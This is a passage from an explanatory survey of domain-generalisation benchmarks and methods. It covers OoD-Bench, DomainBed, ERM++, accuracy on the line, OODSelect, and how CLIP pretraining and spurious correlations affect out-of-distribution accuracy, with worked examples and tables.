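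Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS where accuracy dropped on new domains, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often a new domain causes problems. They also examined shifts that caused little or no drop, including recognising objects for driving in different places and classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews by different users. They warn against relying on artificial shifts to develop methods, citing a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

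### Which methods do better on which kind of shift?

An average over datasets could hide the fact that a method helps with one kind of shift and hurts with another. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of shift separately. Let z be the value of the environmental features, with density p(z) in the training data and q(z) in the test data.

- **Diversity shift** comes from values of z that occur in only one of the two datasets, such as a drawing style that is new at test time. It equals ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz over those values.
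- **Correlation shift** comes from values that occur in both but have a different relation to the label. It equals ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz over those values.

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. Suppose digits are red or green with equal frequency, and colour agrees with the label for 90 per cent of training images and 10 per cent of test images. Both colours appear in training and test images, so the diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.8, for a total of 1.6. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8.

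For real images nobody knows z, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict whether an image and its label came from the training or the test data. They then estimate both shifts from the network's features. In a test with strongly reversed colours, they estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of 0. When they kept the correlation fixed and made the test digits blue, they estimated a correlation shift of 0 and a diversity shift of 0.93. The procedure needs labelled test data, so researchers can use it to classify a benchmark but not to predict which shift will occur at a new hospital.

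By this measure, diversity shift dominates in PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA, and NICO, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. Ye and colleagues gave each method a point for every dataset where its accuracy was above ERM's margin of error, and subtracted one where it was below. The table includes representation self-challenging (RSC), which repeatedly switches off the features a network relies on most, forcing it to learn others.

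| Score relative to ERM | Four datasets with diversity shift | Three datasets with correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| CORAL | 0 | −1 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 |
| V-REx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |
| DANN | −2 | −3 |

No method beat ERM on both kinds of shift. However, the scores do not measure the size of each difference. MMD scores +2 on diversity shift, but its average accuracy is 69.7 per cent, below ERM's 70.5, because it trails ERM by more than four percentage points on TerraIncognita. The accuracies on the other three datasets show where V-REx and GroupDRO gained their points.

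| Accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| GroupDRO | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |
| V-REx | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| IRM | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| MMD | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| RSC | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |

V-REx and GroupDRO beat ERM by more than the margin of error only on Colored MNIST. IRM doubles ERM's accuracy there but is less accurate than ERM on CelebA. Ye and colleagues used labelled test data to choose the settings for both datasets, so the large gains on Colored MNIST show what a researcher could achieve with access to test labels. No method beats ERM by much on CelebA or NICO, which are more realistic.

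DomainBed reports one large improvement over ERM on Colored MNIST that did not need test labels. *Adaptive risk minimisation* (ARM) computes a summary of the domain from the inputs and gives it to the classifier as an extra input. When the target was the domain with 90 per cent agreement, ARM scored 82.0 per cent, compared with 71.7 for ERM. A rule based on shape alone can't exceed 75 per cent, so ARM must have used colour. This was possible because the two training domains had opposite colour relations, and a model can infer which relation holds from the way colours and shapes occur together in unlabelled images. When the target was the reversed domain, neither training domain had a reversed relation, and ARM scored 10.2 per cent.

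### Do pretraining and single test domains distort the ranking?

DomainBed starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yu and colleagues object that this can leak information about the test domain. If the test domain consists of photographs, the network has already been trained on similar images with similar labels, and a method may do well by preserving that knowledge instead of learning from the training domains.

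To test this, they compared *fine-tuning*, which updates the whole network, with *linear probing*, which trains only the last layer. On OfficeHome, linear probing averaged 67.9 per cent accuracy and fine-tuning 65.5. Linear probing also beat eleven of DomainBed's fourteen algorithms there. On PACS, the two methods were about equal when the target domain was photographs, but when it was sketches, fine-tuning scored 77.1 per cent and linear probing 45.9. The training domains therefore matter most for targets that look least like ImageNet.

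Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels or training from scratch. One network pretrained without labels scored 57.3 per cent on OfficeHome with fine-tuning and 43.4 per cent with linear probing. They take this gap as a sign of less leakage, but it could also mean that features learned without labels are harder for a single layer to use.

They also recommend testing each model on several domains at once. DomainBed tunes separately for each test domain, which makes it easier to pick settings that happen to suit that domain. On one half of NICO++, another image collection, choosing by test accuracy raised the average by 1.26 points with one test domain and by 0.72 with three.

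Both changes affect the ranking. The table gives averages over five datasets for some of the ten methods tested, with ranks in brackets. The last two columns are for models pretrained without labels.

| Average accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, labelled pretraining | ResNet-50, unlabelled pretraining | Vision transformer, unlabelled pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
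| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |
| IRM | 67.5 (9) | 65.5 (7) | 71.6 (7) |

SWAD, the weight-averaging method, is first in every column. RSC rises from seventh place to second, and SagNet drops from fourth to ninth. With the ResNet-50 and unlabelled pretraining, RSC and CORAL beat ERM by more than two points, so DomainBed's one-point limit does not hold in every setting. With the vision transformer, their leads shrink to 0.2 points or less, and the changes in rank mean little.

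### What if ERM receives better training?

The standard baseline may itself be too weak. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, keep ERM's objective and improve the rest of the procedure:

1. Start from a network pretrained with stronger data augmentation, and train the new last layer alone before updating the rest.
2. Train until accuracy on held-out data from the training domains stops improving, lowering the learning rate in stages.
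3. Train again for the same number of steps on all the data, including the part previously held out.
4. Average the weights over the course of training.

The table compares results on the five image collections, all obtained with a ResNet-50. The MIRO method keeps the model's features close to those of the pretrained network.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM, longer training | 64.2 |
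| ERM + MIRO | 65.9 |
| SWAD | 66.9 |
| ERM++ without retraining on all the data | 67.7 |
| Ramé and colleagues' weight averaging | 68.0 |
| SWAD + MIRO | 68.1 |
| ERM++ | 68.9 |
| ERM++ with Ramé and colleagues' weight averaging | 69.3 |
| ERM++ + MIRO | 69.4 |

ERM++ has the highest average of any method without additions, but its lead depends on retraining with the held-out data, which the other methods didn't do. Without this step, it is slightly behind the best of them. It also includes weight averaging, so its success doesn't show that plain ERM is enough. Other methods add less to a better baseline. MIRO improves ERM by 1.7 points but ERM++ by only 0.5.

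With a vision transformer, the gap is far larger, with ERM++ averaging 78.6 per cent and ERM 61.1. But Teterwak and colleagues also chose a different pretrained network for ERM++, so the training procedure alone does not explain the difference. Two other methods that build on pretrained models score 78.5 and 78.6.

### Does the same hold for video, sound and other sensors?

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and chose settings by training-domain validation. The tasks were recognising actions in video, diagnosing faults in motors, and judging sentiment from speech, text and facial expressions. The last column below gives the accuracy of a model trained on the target domain.

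| Accuracy (%) | ERM | MOOSA | CMRF | JAT | MBCD | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 65.9 | 67.3 | 74.5 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 91.7 |
| Motor faults under different operating conditions | 69.9 | 78.2 | 74.9 | 70.9 | 69.1 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 75.2 |

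Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which fits the sentiment results, but MOOSA beats ERM by 4.5 points on the kitchen videos and 8.3 on the motors. They are right that no method is best everywhere. MBCD, for example, does well on video but falls below ERM on the other two tasks. But MOOSA, CMRF and JAT each have a higher average accuracy than ERM in all four rows, and they still do when the action models use only two of their three inputs.

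These wins don't necessarily support the invariance assumptions. JAT matches features across domains with gradient reversal, as DANN does, and has the smallest gains of the three. MOOSA instead trains the model to predict one kind of input from another and to balance their influence, while CMRF trains towards flat minima and keeps any one kind of input from dominating the others. MOOSA and CMRF may succeed mainly because they combine sensors better than ERM does, which would also help on the training domains.

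## Do the benchmarks test what the methods assume?

ERM performs well on DomainBed and WILDS, perhaps because environmental features rarely do harm in practice, or perhaps because the benchmarks contain few shifts where they would. The debate over these explanations centres on *accuracy on the line*, a pattern in which models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

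### The pattern and what people infer from it

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They tested each one on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a different distribution. They then plotted the two accuracies against each other on a *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy p with the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84.1 per cent becomes 1, and 97.7 per cent becomes 2.

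On this scale, the models often lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6 per cent of the variance for ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 98.4 per cent for satellite images from later years. Changing the settings, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. OOD accuracy could still be much lower than ID accuracy, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on both.

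The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy did not always hold. On the hospital tissue images in Camelyon17, models with 95 per cent ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50 to 95 per cent. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to small photographs, a linear fit explained only 44 per cent of the variance, but this rose to 93 per cent when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs.

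Where the pattern holds, choosing the model with the best ID accuracy also gives the best or nearly the best OOD accuracy. According to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), many people also infer from this pattern that harmful environmental features are rare. Relying on such features should raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, so if they were common, the line should slope downwards.

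Miller and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to doubt this inference. In their model, the features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ, where the label y is 1 or −1. A new domain replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the standard deviation by γ. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of Δ,

probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy),

and the approximation improves as the number of features grows. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7 per cent ID accuracy has about 91.9 per cent OOD accuracy. This shift weakens every feature by the same proportion, and its random part hardly affects any particular classifier. A shift that reverses the very feature on which the classifiers rely is of a different kind, and the theorem does not cover it.

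### How far must a correlation weaken?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks are *misspecified*, meaning that their correlations don't change in a way that harms models relying on those correlations. Such benchmarks can't show any benefit from removing environmental features. According to an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a useful test requires the correlation to reverse out of distribution or its signal-to-noise ratio to fall far enough.

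A small example shows how far is enough. Suppose an invariant feature has mean y and variance 1 in every domain. An environmental feature has the same mean and variance in training, but its mean is k·y in the new domain. The two features are independent given the label, and the labels are equally common. A rule predicts the label from the sign of

invariant feature + w × environmental feature.

On the probit scale, its accuracy is (1 + w)/√(1 + w²) in training and (1 + kw)/√(1 + w²) in the new domain.

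| Accuracy (%) | Training | New domain, k = 0.8 | New domain, k = 0.2 | New domain, k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 (invariant rule) | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| w = 0.5 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 67.3 |
| w = 1 (ERM) | 92.1 | 89.8 | 80.2 | 50.0 |

With k = 0.8, the environmental feature is weaker than in training but still useful, so the ranking of the three rules does not change. With k = 0.2 or −1, the ranking reverses and accuracy on the line disappears. The invariant rule beats ERM when (1 + k)/√2 < 1, or k is below about 0.41, so the feature must lose about 59 per cent of its effect but need not reverse. The invariant rule also wins if the feature's mean stays the same but extra noise more than triples its variance.

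The reversed ranking depends on the rules differing only in w. Real models also differ in how well they recognise the invariant feature. Suppose two models both use w = 1, but the first extracts an invariant feature with mean y and the second extracts one with mean 2y. They score 92.1 and 98.3 per cent in training, and 50.0 and 76.0 per cent in the domain with k = −1. The second model is better in training and in the new domain, so the pattern holds. Yet the environmental feature harms both models in the new domain, where they would score 84.1 and 97.7 per cent without it. Accuracy on the line is therefore weak evidence that environmental features are harmless, and a dataset that shows the pattern may still be a useful test.

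### Which datasets pass the audit?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined popular OOD datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most showed accuracy on the line. They classify these datasets as misspecified and identify only a few that meet their condition. Colored MNIST meets it by design when the test domain reverses the correlation between colour and label. A later version of the paper recommends looking for natural interventions to use in future benchmarks, such as a pandemic, which can change many correlations at once.

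How demanding a test is also depends on the training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label for 70 per cent of images in the added domain, accuracy on the reversed domain stayed far below the median across domains. When colour agreed for only 20 per cent, the gap was much smaller, because the training data included a domain with reversed colours.

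Other work supports parts of the criticism. *NICO++* measured the shifts in earlier datasets and found that they covered a narrow range, as Dong and colleagues note. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found that higher ID accuracy can go with lower OOD accuracy on real data as well as in artificial examples. When it does, studies that select models by ID accuracy will miss the ones with the best OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

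A benchmark can also be designed to create the conflict. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests models that learn to classify sounds from one or five examples per class. In its hardest setting, the background of a test sound often matches the background of examples from a different class. Accuracy falls as these misleading matches become more common.

### How OODSelect looks for hidden failures

A dataset can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many cases where that pattern fails. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for diagnosing a collapsed lung that used chest tubes as a cue, although doctors insert them after making the diagnosis. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with a collapsed lung have a tube, at the training hospital and at a new one. Model A detects 95 per cent of the cases with a tube and 30 per cent of those without.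 Model B ignores tubes and detects 70 per cent of both. Model A detects 82 per cent of all cases and so scores higher at both hospitals, but it misses most of the untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed *OODSelect* to find such groups when nobody has labelled the tubes. It works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the training domains and record each model's ID accuracy.
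2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Fix a number S, and search for the S examples on which the models' ID and OOD accuracies have the lowest correlation.
4. Recalculate the correlation using models that took no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The method therefore gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to

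minimise over s: corr(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy weighted by s) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²,

with both accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S.

The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60 per cent of these for the search, 20 per cent to choose its settings and 20 per cent for the final result. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as negative. The table gives the largest subset they list for each dataset and two comparison subsets of the same size. The hardest examples are those that the most models got wrong.

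| OOD data | All examples | Size of chosen subset | Chosen subset | Random subset | Hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
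| TerraIncognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The X-ray models learned from four collections and had to decide whether an image from a fifth showed any abnormality. A plot in the same paper shows correlations of 0.86 for all the X-rays and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000, instead of 0.85 and −0.46. The −0.46 has a standard error of 0.14, so its sign is clearer than its exact value. In CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments, a subset with a strongly negative correlation covers almost half the data. In PACS, with sketches as the new domain, only a small subset has such a correlation.

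The 77 per cent is easy to misread, because a large subset on which one model does worse can consist mostly of cases on which the two models hardly differ. Suppose two models classify 100 patients from a new hospital. Both are right about 60 patients, both are wrong about 10, only model A is right about 20, and only model B is right about the last 10. Model A is more accurate overall, at 80 per cent against 70. If we remove 11 of the patients that only model A gets right, model A is right about 69 of the remaining 89 and model B about 70. Model A is therefore worse on a subset with 89 per cent of the patients, even though it does worse than model B on only 10 individuals.

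*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation across many models does not by itself mean that the best model on average is the worst on the new data. It also doesn't measure how much the models differ in accuracy, since a small but consistent difference can produce a strong correlation.

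### Does a subset chosen for its negative correlation prove anything?

Results on the held-out models are the best answer to the objection that a search for a negative correlation among tens of thousands of examples is bound to find one. If the search had only exploited chance errors of the models it used, the correlation should return to its usual positive value for new models. On the X-rays, it weakened but stayed negative even when the search and the final test used different families of networks.

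The random subsets show that a smaller sample alone does not reverse the correlation. They don't address the objection about searching, because nobody selected them for their correlation.

Comparing OODSelect's subsets with the hardest examples is a way to test whether it merely finds difficult cases. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the correlation on the hardest examples as close to zero, but their detailed results vary more. On the X-rays and CivilComments, it is strongly positive at the subset sizes in the table, so difficulty can't explain the chosen subsets. On VLCS and TerraIncognita, it is −0.23 and −0.22, compared with −0.33 and −0.40 for the chosen subsets. The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.18, so difficulty could account for much of the effect there.

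Outliers are another possible cause. The *rank correlation* uses only the order of the models, so it is less sensitive to a few extreme ones. It is −0.32 for the X-ray subset and −0.73 for CivilComments, but +0.35 for PACS and +0.28 for hospital 5 of Camelyon17. The researchers write that their conclusions don't change under this measure, but they do change for PACS and hospital 5.

Wrong labels are harder to rule out as an explanation. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to recognise the true condition and be marked wrong. This would produce a negative correlation for held-out models too. However, the researchers also tested vision-language models without training them on these tasks, and found a correlation of 0.94 on their X-ray subset. This counts against wrong labels as the explanation, because a model that reads X-rays well should disagree with wrong labels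 however it was trained. But the evidence is weak if none of these models reads X-rays well, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a sign of robustness.

There are some clues to what the chosen examples have in common. Normal X-rays make up 39 per cent of the chosen subset and 38 per cent of the full set, so label frequencies are not the explanation. Pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, are more common in the subset (68 per cent) than in the full set (61 per cent). The researchers conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the area around the heart. The difference in frequency supports this only indirectly. A direct test would compare the models on all patients with each condition.

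*ODP-Bench* (2025) provides evidence without searching for bad subsets. It tests algorithms that predict how well models will do on new data. These algorithms failed on datasets whose groups reflected a strong spurious correlation. On PACS split by type of object, the predicted and actual rankings of the models still agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, so dividing the data into groups was not enough to cause the failure.

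Together, these results are strong evidence that averages can hide systematic failures, especially for X-rays and online comments. They don't show that environmental features cause every such failure. The preprint of the OODSelect paper says that accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples. The conference abstract says it "can be an artifact", which is suitably cautious.

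### When are the existing benchmarks good enough?

If future deployments resemble the benchmarks, ERM is a sensible choice. A hospital whose data resemble the fifth X-ray collection, and which cares only about average accuracy, should still prefer models with high in-distribution accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can rely on a correlation that holds in aggregate and still fail a particular group of people. They are responding to the view that such a correlation is not spurious.

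The value of guarding against a reversal depends on how often reversals happen and how much harm they do. In the example with two features, suppose most new domains have k = 0.8 and the rest have k = −1. ERM then has the higher average accuracy as long as fewer than about one in seven new domains are reversed. If each mistake in a reversed domain is five times as harmful as a mistake elsewhere, the threshold falls to about one in thirty.

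Neither kind of benchmark measures how common reversals are. A dataset chosen because ERM fails on it can show whether another method performs better, but not how often such failures occur.

The criticism of the benchmarks is also not evidence that domain generalisation methods work. A misspecified benchmark can't show the benefit of removing environmental features, but the results of Ye and colleagues on realistic datasets with correlation shift suggest that this benefit may be small anyway.

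Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that even among benchmarks built around spurious correlations, the best methods on one did badly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. That requires some idea of which correlations might change. For the collapsed-lung model, it is important to know whether doctors will use it before or after they insert the tube.

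## Do large pretrained models make these assumptions unnecessary?

If a model has already trained on data resembling every domain it could meet, it matters less which correlations might change. Large pretrained models come closer to this than the networks in most of the experiments so far. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with captions from hundreds of millions of pairs or more, mostly from the web. To classify an image, it compares the image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task.

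Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested an open version of CLIP in this way. It scored 97.0 per cent on PACS and 85.4 per cent on OfficeHome. Models fine-tuned on labelled data from every domain, including the target, scored 97.2 and 86.2 per cent. Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier on frozen features from a large CLIP encoder scored 98.6 per cent on PACS. An invariance penalty therefore has almost no room to improve results on these two collections.

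Fine-tuning can even reduce accuracy. When Teterwak and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with ERM on the three PACS styles not used for testing, its accuracy fell from its zero-shot level to 85.2 per cent. But zero-shot CLIP correctly classified only 33.2 per cent of TerraIncognita's camera-trap pictures, compared with 92.4 per cent for a model also trained on the target domain.

### Is it generalisation or prior exposure?

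Yu and colleagues' concern that pretraining leaks information about the test domain applies even more to CLIP. It was probably trained on millions of sketches, so its accuracy on them may reflect learning from sketches in its training data rather than generalisation to a new domain.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by removing sketches and other renditions from CLIP's training data. They labelled thousands of web images by hand as natural images (mostly photographs), renditions (sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort about 200 million images from LAION, a public web collection, and found that at least 7.9 per cent were renditions. They trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images and, for comparison, on sets of the same size that included renditions. They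 also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed natural images with renditions.

| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 13 million renditions, the rest natural images | 39.0 | 40.8 |

When CLIP is trained without renditions, it loses more than half its accuracy on them, but its accuracy on natural images does not fall. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap. The true loss may be larger, because the researchers set the filter to be right for 98 per cent of the images it accepted, and up to a million or so images in the larger set may not be natural.

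The models still generalise somewhat. An accuracy of 17.8 per cent is far above chance with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions in their training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

Varied training data also helps a model handle a style missing from that data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on controlled mixtures of styles and tested it on sketches of selected classes.

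| Training data | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5 |
| Natural images and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other test classes | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of objects outside the test's list of classes | 36.9 |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Four other styles closed a little over 40 per cent of the gap between the first row and the last, but they did not help with every style. Generalisation to Quickdraw, a collection of very simple line drawings, failed.

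The third row is more surprising because adding sketches slightly lowered accuracy on sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut. If the training sketches show only some of the classes, the model can treat the sketch style as evidence for those classes. Sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test did not create this shortcut, and adding them helped. Exposure to a domain can thus introduce an environmental feature if the examples cover only some of the classes. This fits Vuong and colleagues' strong version of domain coverage, which requires every combination of invariant and environmental features.

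*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) instead made a trained CLIP model unlearn domains similar to the targets. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, existing methods lost more accuracy the further a target was from the training data. The paper's own method stayed close to the zero-shot model. Unlearning can also damage other abilities, so this is weaker evidence than results from models trained from scratch.

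### Do the methods help where pretraining did not?

Teterwak and colleagues split the DomainBed images by how well CLIP had learned them before fine-tuning. They scored each image by the cosine similarity between its features and those of its correct label. They discarded images with very low scores, many of which had wrong labels, and those with very high scores, which often contained the label as text. They then divided the rest at a score of 0.21.

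MIRO keeps features close to those of the pretrained network, and CLIPood keeps both the weights and the outputs close to the pretrained model's. MIRO appears below combined with a form of weight averaging.

| Average accuracy on five collections (%) | All images | Well-learned images | Poorly learned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
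| SWAD | 72.2 | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MIRO + weight averaging | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the target as well | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CORAL, the only method here that matches features across domains, does slightly worse than ERM in every column. The methods that preserve what the network learned in pretraining do best, which suggests that ERM's main problem here is forgetting.

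CLIPood loses 27.6 points between the well-learned and the poorly learned images. Some of this loss is due to the difficulty of the images, since the model trained on the target also loses 15.2 points. The score does not measure exposure directly, because it tends to be lower when the object is small, and a small object is hard to recognise however many similar pictures the model has seen. But difficulty alone does not explain why the gap between CLIPood and the model trained on the target grows from 6.3 to 18.7 points. Much of this gap comes from TerraIncognita, without which it grows from 0.4 to 7.6 points.

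Pretraining relaxes the domain coverage assumption. A project with four training domains no longer depends on those four to reveal every feature that varies, because the pretraining data contain many more domains. The assumption still matters for domains that are rare on the web, such as night-time camera-trap pictures.

### Which shortcuts survive pretraining?

Web data also contain correlations of their own. People with umbrellas are usually standing in the rain, so a model may answer "rainy" when it sees an umbrella on a sunny day. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a test of such errors for models that answer questions about images:

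1. They collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911 in existing benchmarks.
2. GPT-4o proposed 1,717 errors that a misleading feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each of these, GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description.
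5. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate when the feature was present.

The table gives results for five of the 15 models they tested. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same benchmarks.

| Accuracy (%) | Original images | Generated images with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
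| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

The best score on the original images, 37.9 per cent, is below chance. GPT-4o scored low on them because every question was one it had already got wrong. The other models may have scored low because they share its mistakes, or because some of the benchmarks' answers are incorrect. The generated images are a fairer test, but no model was right much more than half the time on those either.

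Some harmless questions could also have passed the last step by chance. If a model is right on 70 per cent of images with or without the feature, a test with ten images of each kind will still show a drop of 30 points or more about 11 per cent of the time. With three models that err independently, about 30 per cent of harmless questions would pass. Of the 194 candidates, 64 per cent passed, so chance can't explain most of the passes.

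Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on generated images for some of the correlations raised its accuracy on other correlations from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2 to 67.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of avoiding shortcuts. The model may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is usually right on ordinary questions.

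Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, but two studies from 2026 suggest that scale alone does not remove the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models without fine-tuning. In one of their tests, UrbanCars, the model must classify a car as an urban or country type, and both the background and a nearby object can mislead it. The table gives rank correlations across the models.

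| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, one shortcut (CelebA) | Worst-group accuracy, two shortcuts (UrbanCars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Comparisons that varied only model size gave similar results. Larger models scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet on average and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, although about as many of the UrbanCars comparisons improved as got worse. Models trained on more data tended to have better worst-group accuracy, as one would expect if coverage helps. Sarridis and colleagues also attribute a 25-point advantage on UrbanCars to curated data alone, but the two averages they compare come from different sets of models.

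Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how much recognition depends on an object's usual neighbours. If p(i) is the share of images that contain object i, and p(i, j) the share that contain both i and j, their measure of how typical a pair is equals

log[p(i, j) / (p(i)·p(j))] / (−log p(i, j)).

Normalised pointwise mutual information measures how strongly two objects are associated. It is 0 if they occur independently and 1 if they always occur together. If 1 per cent of images contain a toaster, 2 per cent a microwave and 0.5 per cent both, the value is about 0.61. Across five families of models, scores were 5 to 11 points lower when objects appeared in unusual combinations. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not consistently narrow it.

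Photographs with odd combinations may also be harder for other reasons, such as clutter. Retraining some models on images with unusual partners pasted in tests how much the combinations themselves matter. It reduced the gap by up to 23.0 points on generated scenes but by at most 1.6 points on photographs. The combinations seen in training clearly matter, but they may explain only a small part of the gap in photographs.

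*Causal-HalBench* (2025) reports that recent models such as Qwen2.5-VL can beat older ones on general benchmarks and still be markedly more susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Reward models that hardly use the image

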